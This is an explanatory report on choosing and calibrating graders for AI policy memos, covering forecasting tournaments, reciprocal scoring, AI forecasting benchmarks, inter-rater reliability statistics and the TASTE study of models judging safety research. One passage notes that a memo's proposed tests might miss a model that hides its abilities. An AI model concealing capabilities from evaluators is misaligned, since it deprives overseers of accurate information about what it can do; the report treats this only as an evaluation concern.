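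FRI tried again with 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Participants worked together to find questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. Neither group changed its view much, and participants expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about a twentieth of the gap.

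By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had answers. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering in their own field had nearly identical accuracy on these questions. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but individual participants in both did no better than a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. For a developer buying forecasts, pooling several people's answers therefore mattered much more than choosing between the two groups.

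The overall parity hides a difference on AI. The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to what actually happened.

| Result that AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
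| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Experts gave each of these outcomes at least twice the probability that superforecasters did. But all four reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so they amount to fewer than four independent tests. Experts also expected faster progress in climate technology than superforecasters did, which made them less accurate there. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual total was 0.01 million. Experts may have done better on AI partly because they expect technology in general to move fast.

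Superforecasters and subject experts both predicted progress that was too slow in AI and too fast in hydrogen. Averaging their forecasts would not have removed this shared bias.

FRI found correlations close to zero between accuracy on short-run questions and beliefs about long-run risks, so a developer probably can't settle the dispute about extinction by trusting whoever was most accurate on the short-run questions.

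### Forecasts of AI since 2025

FRI has continued to survey both groups in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). By the spring of 2026, superforecasters were no longer the more cautious group. FRI reports in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) that the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the median expert said 2030. FRI defined artificial general intelligence as AI that beats nearly all professionals at non-physical work at a reasonable cost. Assuming it arrives this century, the median forecast was 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts.

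That last question resolves by opinion, since forecasters predict when more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree that such a system exists. A forecast of what the panel will believe can differ from a forecast of what AI will do. Questions like this are easy to misread, and FRI revised its first LEAP report after readers of *Introducing LEAP* pointed out an error in how it described one.

Superforecasters also revised their views more than experts did. For people who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average rating of AI's impact by 2040 rose 0.39 points among superforecasters and 0.20 among experts, on a scale that goes up to 10. The larger revision could reflect open-mindedness, or just a lower starting point, since superforecasters still ended with the slightly lower average. Both groups again underestimated the pace of AI progress. They predicted that by the end of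 2026 the longest software tasks AI could complete with 80% success would take a person about three and a half hours, but a model had passed three hours before the survey closed in May.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress, while company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. The experts also made large errors. In December 2024, more than a thousand published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematical problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems. In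 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, which its AI agents had found.

Todd chose which forecasts to score, and many of them depend on a single trend. Anyone inclined to expect rapid progress would have scored well in this period, including company leaders with a commercial reason to be optimistic. The XPT questions are better evidence because FRI set them in 2022, and superforecasters also did worse than experts on the ones about AI. A developer should therefore not rely on superforecasters alone to grade the memo's claims about what AI models will be able to do in three years. Most of the memo's other claims depend much less on the speed of AI progress.

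### From forecasting to grading

None of these studies asked either group to grade advice. Forecasters estimate probabilities, while graders judge the quality of someone else's argument. Some skills help with both tasks, such as noticing when a writer has ignored how often similar events happened in the past. But a superforecaster could correctly give a 90% chance that developers will oppose a requirement and still miss that the memo proposing it relies on a repealed statute. An engineer who is badly overconfident when predicting dates might notice that the memo's proposed tests would not detect a model that hides its abilities.

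Research on forecasters' written explanations is slightly more relevant. Karvetski and colleagues (2021), in *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?*, used software to analyse the reasons that forecasters of varying skill gave for their answers. Top forecasters compared the case at hand with more groups of similar cases and weighed conflicting considerations more. Training and teamwork, which improve accuracy, made other people's explanations more like those of top forecasters. The developer could include both habits in a rubric for the testing memo. However, the study concerns how good forecasters write, and people who write good explanations may not be good judges of other people's. A model trained on such a rubric could also learn to mention past cases without drawing any lessons from them.

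The XPT's participants read one another's arguments, and hardly anyone changed their mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues think this would be puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence, but less so if they were looking for confirmation on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. If that explanation is right, both groups are at risk of conclusion bias when they grade arguments about distant risks. The tournament can't confirm it, though, because a reader can think an argument is good and still find it outweighed, as the philosophers in Cooper and colleagues' example do.

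Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose measuring how insightful an explanation is by asking people to predict how others will judge it, but they do not test which judges would do this well. The case for using superforecasters or subject experts to grade advice therefore rests on inference from what they know and how they forecast.

### Reciprocal scoring

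A developer who hires graders also needs a way to reward careful work on questions whose answers will never be known, such as whether testing would halve the risk of an incident. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, including Tetlock, 2021) suggests dividing skilled forecasters into two groups that cannot communicate. Each person earns more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median. If everyone expects the others to work hard and try to be accurate, the best way to match them is to do the same.

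The paper describes a forecaster who cares about the truth θ and about the average f̄ of the other forecasts. The forecaster pays a cost C(e) for effort e and chooses a forecast f to maximise:

U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

α is how much the forecaster cares about being right, and π is the size of the prize for matching the others. The best forecast is an average of the forecaster's own estimate and the forecast expected from the others, weighted by α and π. Under the model's assumption that each forecaster's information is unbiased (scattered evenly around the truth), the two are equal, so the forecaster should report an honest estimate. A larger prize then makes effort worthwhile.

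Karger, Monrad and colleagues had 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, that would be known within the month. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another for matching a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a third entered a random draw. Median standardised error, where lower is better, was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal scoring group and −0.34 for the random draw group. A set of 17 superforecasters scored −0.87. On a second measure, which used the full range of each forecast, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than rewarding accuracy. The result is encouraging, but participants were trying to match people with proven skill at the same task, and no comparable panel of proven graders exists for policy advice.

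In the second study, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. For each policy, Karger, Monrad and colleagues asked for one forecast without any change and another assuming that the government introduced the policy immediately, with everything else equal. The difference between the two forecasts is the policy's estimated effect. This design avoids a problem the ministry will also face. If forecasters expect governments to require AI testing only after alarming incidents, they will consider incidents more likely in a country with the requirement, even if testing prevents some.

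The two teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Some of their ranking fits later research, such as the low place of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. But the teams ranked a stay-at-home order first among single policies, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. The order in the tournament was stricter than most real ones, however. The forecasts that could be checked against actual deaths were too low. The pooled median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual total was just under 379,000. For 2021, the median was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September.

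Nobody could have detected those errors from the agreement between the teams. If both groups share a bias, the method rewards people for reproducing it, and can lead even someone who knows better to do so. Suppose a grader thinks the testing memo deserves a 4 because it ignores staffing, but expects the other panel's median to be 7. If the prize matters three times as much to this grader as the truth does, the grader's best answer under the formula is (4 + 3 × 7) / 4, or 6.25. A larger prize would move the answer even further from 4. Seven of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 study admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though they said the differences were small.

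Drawing one panel from superforecasters and the other from experts should help where the two groups make different mistakes. It would not have helped with AI progress, which both groups underestimated. The developer can limit the damage from shared mistakes by asking each grader for a private opinion before asking them to predict the other panel's median, and training only on the private opinion. The prize for accurate predictions still encourages graders to consider what a well-informed stranger would notice. If a grader gives a memo a 4 but predicts a 7, someone should also review the memo again.

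### AI forecasters

The developer may not need to hire superforecasters for the forecasts. FRI's ForecastBench scores AI systems on real questions and compares them with superforecasters. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, FRI reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. The leading system came from Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the one FRI found would occur by chance about 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were a little further behind.

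Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, had already objected to such claims in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). It was responding to a survey FRI published in February, in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028. Good Judgment pointed out that superforecasters had answered ForecastBench's questions only once, in 2024. AI systems now answer different questions, so FRI has to adjust statistically for difficulty. Many questions concern data-rich subjects such as weather and finance, which favour AI systems that can look up the data. New systems enter every two weeks, so one might beat the benchmark by luck. The benchmark also doesn't test teamwork or deciding which questions to ask.

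One of Good Judgment's arguments was that superforecasters were almost 50% more accurate than any AI on questions taken from prediction markets, which call for more judgment. Within months, by July, Cassi's system ranked above them on those questions too. The objection to the 2024 baseline still stood, and FRI acknowledged that its comparison becomes less reliable with time. However, the benchmark compares one AI system with the median of a crowd of superforecasters, as a reader noted under FRI's *How well can large language models predict the future?* A crowd's median is usually more accurate than most of its members, so a system that matches it probably beats the typical superforecaster working alone.

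In a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time, so the human baseline is not out of date. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. The gap had been about 20 points a year earlier. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

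These results weaken the case for paying superforecasters to predict whether two large developers will oppose the requirement within six months, because AI systems can answer that about as well and far more quickly. They weaken it less for the memo's central question, which is what testing would change. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that FRI found in about 2025 that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as what will happen if a government adopts a policy. Researchers Alexander spoke to in November 2026 thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions. Questions about causes are even harder to score. FRI is testing AI on a strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

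AI progress also suggests that forecasting and grading are separate skills. In the summer of 2026, AI systems matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, while the best models remained below expert level at rating the arguments in LMCA. The comparison is loose because the leading forecasting systems are specialised products, whereas Cooper and colleagues tested general models. The two skills may also be related differently in people than in machines. Still, a developer who would not accept a ForecastBench score as proof that an AI system can grade policy memos should be equally careful with a superforecaster's record.

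### Dividing the work on the memo

The developer doesn't have to choose one group for everything. Hatch, of Good Judgment, argues that the best results come from using superforecasters and experts together. For the testing memo, the developer could divide the work like this:

| Part of the memo | Who should grade it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether current law lets the institute compel access to models | Lawyers | The answer depends on statutes and how courts read them |
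| Whether the proposed tests would find a dangerous ability | Engineers who have tested models | A good forecasting record is no substitute for technical knowledge |
| Whether large developers will oppose the requirement within six months | AI forecasters, with superforecasters checking a sample | The question is short and will resolve |
| Whether testing would cut the risk from 10% to 5% | Superforecasters and experts, separately | Nobody will ever observe the answer, and the groups may make different mistakes |
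| How capable models will be in three years | Experts and superforecasters, with recent trends in front of them | Both groups have been too slow, superforecasters more so |
| Whether the memo has missed something important | People who have run a regulator, plus a few outsiders | Practical experience exposes gaps that the text doesn't reveal |

An engineer should check the memo's technical claims before superforecasters grade its estimate of the risk. Otherwise, the superforecasters may reward a sensible calculation that starts from a false premise. The engineer should correct only facts, so that the other graders don't see the engineer's opinion of the recommendation.

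The developer should also keep the two groups' estimates separate. Suppose the experts think testing would cut the risk of an incident from 10% to 4%, and the superforecasters think it would cut it only to 9%. If an incident is a loss of 100 units, testing is worth 6 units by the experts' estimate and 1 by the superforecasters'. If delay causes a loss of 3 units, the experts should support a testing requirement and the superforecasters should oppose it. The average estimate of testing's value, 3.5 units, slightly exceeds the loss from delay, so a model trained on that average would learn that the case for testing is weak but sufficient, which neither group believes.

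### A trial with both groups

Much of this division rests on inference, and the developer can test it by having both groups grade the same memos. Asking both groups the same questions about AI policy is practical. METR (2025) did so on a small scale with FRI, when 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted what would follow from several hypothetical results in AI research. A grading trial would need more people, with the number depending on the developer's budget, and would run as follows.

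1. Writers prepare pairs of memos on real policy questions. Both memos in a pair make the same recommendation, and the trial includes equal numbers of pairs for and against each policy, because experts may apply stricter standards to conclusions they dislike.
2. Each memo contains several forecasts that will resolve within a year. The organisers also plant faults in some memos, such as a misquoted statute, a calculation that contradicts the recommendation, or a missing section on staffing.
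3. Superforecasters and subject experts grade every memo alone, without knowing who or what wrote it. They mark the forecasts, the reasoning and the whole memo separately. A group of educated people with neither qualification does the same, and so does a current AI model.
4. After grading a memo, each person gives their own probabilities for its forecasts.
5. When the answers arrive, the organisers compare the grades with the memos' Brier scores and count how many planted faults each group caught.

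The fourth step separates the ability to judge forecasts from the ability to make them, since the grades alone would mix the two. A superforecaster might give a memo a high mark simply because its probabilities are close to their own. If a group's marks for forecasts predict accuracy no better than the distance between the memo's probabilities and the group's own, the marks add nothing beyond the group's forecasts, and AI systems can increasingly supply forecasts.

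The trial has to be fairly large because luck affects every comparison. Suppose one memo gives an event a 70% chance and its partner gives it 30%, when the true chance is 60%. The first forecast is better, but it will turn out to be closer only 60% of the time, so even perfect graders would look right in only 60% of such comparisons, against 50% for people who guess. With 200 independent comparisons for each group, chance alone typically produces a difference of about five percentage points, so the trial could only just distinguish perfect graders from guessers. Several forecasts that depend on the same event count as roughly one comparison.

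The planted faults don't depend on luck, and they test the parts of advice that no outcome will settle. But lawyers will catch legal errors and forecasters will catch neglected base rates, so whoever chooses the mix of faults can decide which group scores higher. The organisers should draw the faults from mistakes that AI models make in policy memos, in roughly the same proportions, and report the results for each kind of fault separately.

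Accuracy on one-year forecasts may also not carry over to long-run judgments, and nobody will be able to check that for years. If superforecasters are more accurate on the resolvable forecasts, the developer has good reason to let them grade such forecasts, but not overrule engineers on whether the proposed tests would work. If experts catch more missing considerations, they should grade for completeness even if their own forecasts are poor. If the educated generalists do as well as either group on some part of the memo, the developer can stop paying for scarce expertise on that part.

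## Measuring and reducing disagreement among experts

In the first batch of graded memos, one lawyer may have given the testing memo a 4 and another an 8. The developer needs to know how common such gaps are and whether closing them would make the ratings more accurate. Several statistics measure how often raters disagree and by how much, but each can be misleading. It is harder to tell whether closing the gaps would improve accuracy, because agreement can improve while accuracy stays the same.

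### Four measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It can be high even when the raters are guessing. Suppose two experts decide whether each of 100 memos is fit to send to a minister, and each passes 90. If both chose at random which ones to pass, they would still agree on about 82, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each verdict, then:

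κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two experts agree on 84 of 100 memos and would agree on 82 by chance, kappa is 0.02 / 0.18, or 0.11. Kappa also depends on the mix of memos. Two experts who each judge 90% of memos correctly, and make their mistakes independently, agree 82% of the time. If half the memos are fit to send, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.64. If 95% are fit to send, chance agreement is 76% and kappa falls to 0.25, though the experts are just as accurate. Basic kappa also handles only two raters, and it counts ratings of 7 and 8 as the same disagreement as ratings of 1 and 10.

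Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters and for scores as well as categories. It also allows for missing ratings, which suits a developer whose experts each read only some of the memos:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same item and D_e is the average disagreement between two ratings drawn at random from the whole pool. For scores, analysts usually measure disagreement by the squared difference. If that averages 2 between ratings of the same memo and 5 across the pool, alpha is 0.6. Like kappa, alpha is sensitive to the mix of items, and it also depends on how disagreement is measured. An analyst who treats a ten-point scale as ten unrelated categories can get a low alpha from experts who are never more than a point apart.

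The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between items:

ICC = V_items / (V_items + V_raters + V_error)

V_raters measures how much raters differ in severity, and V_error covers everything else. Another version of the formula leaves out V_raters and suits a developer who only needs a ranking, because a rater's severity does not affect the ranking. With any version, analysts should say whether the figure describes one rater or the average of several, because the average is more reliable.

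The ICC is misleading when the items are too similar or too varied. If V_items is 4 and the other two terms add up to 4, the ICC is 0.5. If the developer then removes the weak memos and V_items falls to 1, the ICC drops to 0.2, even though no rater has become worse. Adding very bad memos raises the ICC without any rater improving. The developer should measure agreement on memos as good as the ones the model will write, and publish the spread of scores alongside the ICC.

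None of the four measures detects errors that all the experts share, so the five experts who overlooked the testing institute's staffing problem would look reliable on any of them.

### How many raters to average

Averaging reduces random error, and a short derivation shows by how much. Suppose each score is the sum of what all raters see in a memo, which has variance V across memos, and a random error with variance W. The reliability of one rater is then r = V / (V + W). Averaging k raters leaves V unchanged and divides the error variance by k, so the reliability of the average is:

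R = V / (V + W/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. Solving it for k gives the number of raters needed:

k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

If one rater has a reliability of 0.20 and the developer wants 0.80, the number of raters needed, k, is (0.8 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.2), or 16. Reaching 0.90 would take 36 raters. If one rater has a reliability of 0.50, four raters are enough to reach 0.80, so improving the question or the rubric can save a lot of expert time by making each rater more reliable.

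The closest test of this on policy-like writing comes from US intelligence. After the failures over the 9/11 attacks and Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, the intelligence agencies adopted Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), a set of standards for analytic reports that includes explaining uncertainties and considering alternatives. *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) tested whether different people apply the standards the same way. The study recruited 15 people who had or were studying for research degrees and had marked essays before. After two hours of training, all 15 independently scored 64 reports on four invented intelligence problems, using eight of the standards. The table compares the measured reliability of their total scores with the Spearman-Brown prediction from the single-rater figure.

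| Raters averaged | Measured ICC | Predicted from one rater |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.366 | – |
| 2 | 0.498 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.608 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.768 | 0.78 |
| 15 | 0.897 | 0.90 |

The formula fits well, though the last row is not an independent test because the single-rater figure comes from the same 15 people. Marcoci and colleagues call the reliability of one rater poor and recommend using at least three. Reaching a reliability of 0.80 would take seven raters, according to the formula.

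Raters agreed very little about whether a report used visual information effectively. Dropping that criterion raised the reliability of three raters from 0.608 to 0.759, almost as much as doubling the number of raters. In interviews afterwards, the raters described other problems with the rubric. It gave reports credit for having certain features, even if those features were poor. A report that stated a probability without explaining it could score "fair", while one that tried to explain it and got it wrong lost marks. The rubric also gave no weights for the criteria, so raters relied on their own sense of what mattered.

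The raters were experienced markers, not intelligence analysts, and each problem came with all the information needed to solve it. Marcoci and colleagues expect real problems to be harder to assess. They also point out that consistent scores may still fail to capture the quality of the reasoning. This can happen because V in the derivation includes any bias the raters share, such as a dislike of staffing plans, so averaging the scores of more raters also measures that bias more reliably.

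### From agreement to accuracy

For pairwise comparisons, a developer can estimate accuracy from agreement, but only under strong assumptions. Suppose one memo in each pair really is better, and two raters each pick it with probability p. If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

a = p² + (1 − p)²

Rearranging gives 2a − 1 = (2p − 1)². If the raters are right more often than not, then:

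p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

If raters are right more often than not, agreement of 53% implies accuracy of about 62%, and agreement of 68% implies 80%. Raters who agree only slightly more often than chance may therefore be more accurate than their agreement suggests, because one rater's error produces a disagreement whenever the other is right. The condition is necessary because two raters who are each wrong 80% of the time also agree 68% of the time.

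The formula fails when raters share a bias. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, agreement becomes:

a = p² + (1 − p)² + 2ρp(1 − p)

Raters who pick the better memo only half the time will agree on 68% of pairs if the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.36. The same 68% can therefore come from raters who are right 80% of the time and err independently, or from raters who do no better than chance but make many of the same mistakes. Experts who trained together and read the same literature could plausibly have errors this correlated. If agreement is 68%, the developer should treat 80% as an optimistic estimate of accuracy, unless some pairs include planted faults or resolvable forecasts that allow accuracy to be measured directly.

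The formula is also harder to apply when raters differ in accuracy. If one is right with probability p and the other with probability q, their agreement rate a satisfies 2a − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1), so a weak second rater makes the first look less accurate than they are.

### Agreement in other expert work

Academic reviewers judge complex documents as part of their work, and they agree only slightly. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering more than 19,000 manuscripts. The average ICC was 0.34 and the average kappa was 0.17. This ICC is close to the figure for one marker of intelligence reports, and reaching a reliability of 0.80 would take eight reviewers.

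In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health and found no agreement about their quality. But all 25 had eventually won funding, some after revision, so none was likely to be bad. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) showed in *When Zero May Not Be Zero* that restricting a sample to the best proposals can push a reliability estimate to zero even when reviewers agree moderately across the full range. Measured agreement among experts will likewise fall as the developer's model improves and stops writing poor memos.

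Professionals agree more when they compare finished work in their own occupation. *GDPval* (Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) collected realistic tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal brief. Experienced professionals compared AI and human work without knowing which was which. Two human graders agreed 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with human graders 66% of the time. Graders could call two pieces equally good, so the accuracy formula doesn't strictly apply. Many of the tasks also came with a clear brief and an accepted professional standard, but there is no such standard for a memo on AI testing.

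Direct evidence about policy experts is scarce. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett et al., 2023), the best-known survey of AI governance specialists, measures agreement with recommendations. It asked 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 statements on what leading AI developers should do. Several statements, including that developers should assess risks before deployment, each received 98% agreement. These results provide little evidence about whether the experts could tell a good memo from a bad one. If 98% of a panel endorses a recommendation, two members picked at random will give the same verdict on it about 96% of the time, regardless of the quality of the memo containing it.

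### The TASTE experiment

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) reports a more informative experiment on how to reduce disagreement. The researchers, from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, wanted to test whether AI models can judge AI safety research. They needed labels that experts would accept, but the experts' first opinions hardly agreed.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 empirical safety proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated them. Four researchers read each set of three and gave every proposal separate scores from 1 to 5 for overall quality, research direction and approach. They also reported weak, medium or strong confidence for each set. The four then split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements for about twelve minutes per set. Each person then privately revised their scores,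 without having to reach a consensus.

The two pairs never discussed a set with each other, so each could test the other's labels as held-out raters, meaning raters whose judgments did not help make the label. This is a stricter test than LMCA's discussion exercise, which measured how close people came to an average that included their own revised scores. If one researcher simply persuades another, they will agree with each other, but they won't necessarily agree more with two people who never heard the conversation.

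Baig and colleagues report that agreement with held-out researchers rose from 53% to 68%. The full results are more mixed:

| Confidence of the researcher who made the label | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

The headline compares the "any" confidence figure before discussion (53%) with the "strong" confidence figure after it (68%). Discussion alone lowered agreement to 49%, and filtering for strong confidence alone raised it to 59%.

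### What the gain of 15 points means

The most favourable explanation is that discussion makes confidence more informative. A researcher who has misread a proposal may feel sure of a score until a colleague points out the mistake. Someone who is still confident after hearing the other side probably has a better reason to be. Baig and colleagues averaged each confident researcher's first scores with those of their discussion partner. Agreement was 57%, no better than before averaging, which suggests that discussion did more than average the two researchers' views.

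The evidence for this is thin, however. The strong-confidence figures rest on 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after. With so few comparisons, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about eight points, and the observed difference was nine. The fall from 53% to 49% could also be due to chance. Agreement rose for all seven researchers who gave confident labels after discussion, but one of them supplied 30 of the 58 comparisons in that analysis, and this person's agreement rose only from 59% to 62%. The other six supplied 28 between them. Baig and colleagues also collected ratings on another 24 questions from four of the researchers, using proposals generated in a slightly different way. Agreement on those questions was much lower, and they left those ratings out.

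The filter also changes which proposals are in the sample. If errors are independent, the held-out researchers must have been right on at least 68% of the confidently labeled pairs to reach 68% agreement, even if the labels were perfect. Yet across all pairs after discussion, researchers agreed no more than chance would predict. The confident labels therefore seem to fall on pairs that everyone finds easier. Selecting those pairs is fine for building a test with dependable answers, but it doesn't show that the procedure makes experts better at judging hard cases. Fewer than a fifth of the comparisons after discussion came from confident labels, and a developer who kept only those would learn little about the memos that most need expert judgment.

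To produce the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose overall scores differed by at least two points, which raised agreement on proposals for the same question from 68% to 83%. They also compared proposals written for different questions, which supplied many more pairs, and limited each proposal to ten appearances. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

Each of the benchmark's 92 labels records one researcher's preference between two proposals. One person supplied 38 of the labels, and two people together supplied 65. Held-out researchers agreed with the labels 77% of the time. Often no held-out researcher had rated both proposals in a pair, so this estimate uses a randomly chosen held-out score for each proposal. Baig and colleagues also report a more conventional figure of 83%, based only on people who scored both proposals, but it covers just 50 of the pairs.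 Removing the four proposals that appear most often lowers agreement to about 70%. On 16 of the 92 pairs, most held-out judgments went against the label.

### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a model, Claude Fable 5, summarise 129 disagreements, propose a set of causes and assign each disagreement to one. It found that:

- 23% came from different empirical expectations, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases.
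- 21% came from giving different weights to importance, tractability and novelty.
- 17% came from one researcher misreading the proposal.
- 9% came from one researcher not knowing about relevant earlier work.
- 6% came from text that both researchers found confusing.
- 5% came from uncertainty about how far a proposal had to answer the question.
- 19% had other causes.

Misreading, confusing text and uncertainty about the question account for 28% of disagreements. A developer could prevent many of these with clearer memos and instructions, before paying for any discussion. Another 9% could be resolved with just a shared reading list. The two largest causes are harder to remove, and adding more raters of the same kind would show only how common each opinion is. Baig and colleagues recommend giving experts proposals closer to their own specialities to reduce disagreements about empirical questions.

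The percentages are rough because one model both invented the categories and applied them. Disagreements about facts are also hard to distinguish from disagreements about values. A researcher who calls a project unimportant may be expressing a value or predicting that nobody will use the result. Policy memos would probably produce a larger share of disputes about values, since ministers must trade off the interests of different groups.

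### How AI models score on TASTE

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models on the 92 pairs, where guessing would score 50% on average. Claude Fable 5 came first with 60%, followed by Kimi K3 with 59% and Grok 4.5 with 58%. Claude Opus 5, which led the Conceptual Reasoning Index that month, scored 51%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41%.

With so few pairs, a model that guesses will typically score about five points above or below 50%. The best of 19 independent guessers would score about 60% on average, so first place alone doesn't show that Fable 5 has any skill. Its other results are better evidence. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed more reasoning, and by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time. It also reached 69% on pairs written for different questions when it could see the questions.

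On pairs of proposals written for the same question, Fable 5 scored only 31%. The instructions were to judge each proposal on its merits, not on how closely it answered the question, but the models still rated the closer answer higher. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on these pairs by an average of 17 points, though there were only 18 pairs. A model grading policy memos might likewise score a memo that follows the ministry's wording above one that points out that the ministry has asked the wrong question.

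Newer models did not clearly score higher than older ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, scored 56%, five points more than Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026.

Models' research judgment looks different when it is scored by experimental results. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave models and 24 human experts eight fixed research problems. Participants chose the experiments, a separate AI agent carried them out, and the score depended on the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the score of the best human attempts with less than half the computing. But Sherburn tested how well models investigate a problem they have been given, while TASTE is about choosing which project is worth starting, and a model could be good at the first and poor at the second. Some of the models' disagreements with TASTE's labels may also be due to errors in the labels, and for policy memos,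 no experiment will settle whether the labels are wrong.

### Delphi, IDEA and the danger of conformity

The RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method early in the Cold War to combine expert opinions. Experts answer a question privately, a coordinator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts revise their answers. This repeats for several rounds. The experts never meet, so a senior or talkative member can't dominate. *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes a trial in which seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cripple American arms production. Over five rounds, the spread in their estimates shrank from a hundredfold to roughly twofold. Nobody ever learned the right answer, so the trial couldn't show whether the estimates had become more accurate.

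*A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming and colleagues, 2018) describes a method whose name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts first research the question and record a private estimate. They then see one another's anonymous estimates and discuss them with a facilitator, who asks for evidence and clears up differences in how people understood the question. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the organisers average these instead of asking for a consensus. Baig and colleagues describe their own procedure as similar.

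Discussion in small groups can improve accuracy when a question has a correct answer. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas et al., 2018) reports an experiment in which more than 5,000 people at a live event answered questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone and then agreed on answers in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers. The groups worked separately, so a mistake in one did not spread to the others.

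Discussion does harm when people copy one another. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, showed 144 students other people's estimates on factual questions. The students' answers moved closer together and the students became more confident, but their average did not become more accurate. Confidence filters can therefore mislead, since a rater may report strong confidence only because their discussion partner happened to agree with them.

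The same danger appears among experts on grant panels. *Your comments are meaner than your score* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017) describes a study in which four panels of experienced reviewers scored the same applications. After discussion, reviewers agreed more with the other members of their own panel, but the panels agreed less with one another. Each panel had apparently settled on its own standard. The drop from 53% to 49% in TASTE may have the same cause, if it is more than chance. In both cases, a developer who measured agreement only within each discussion group would have reported success.

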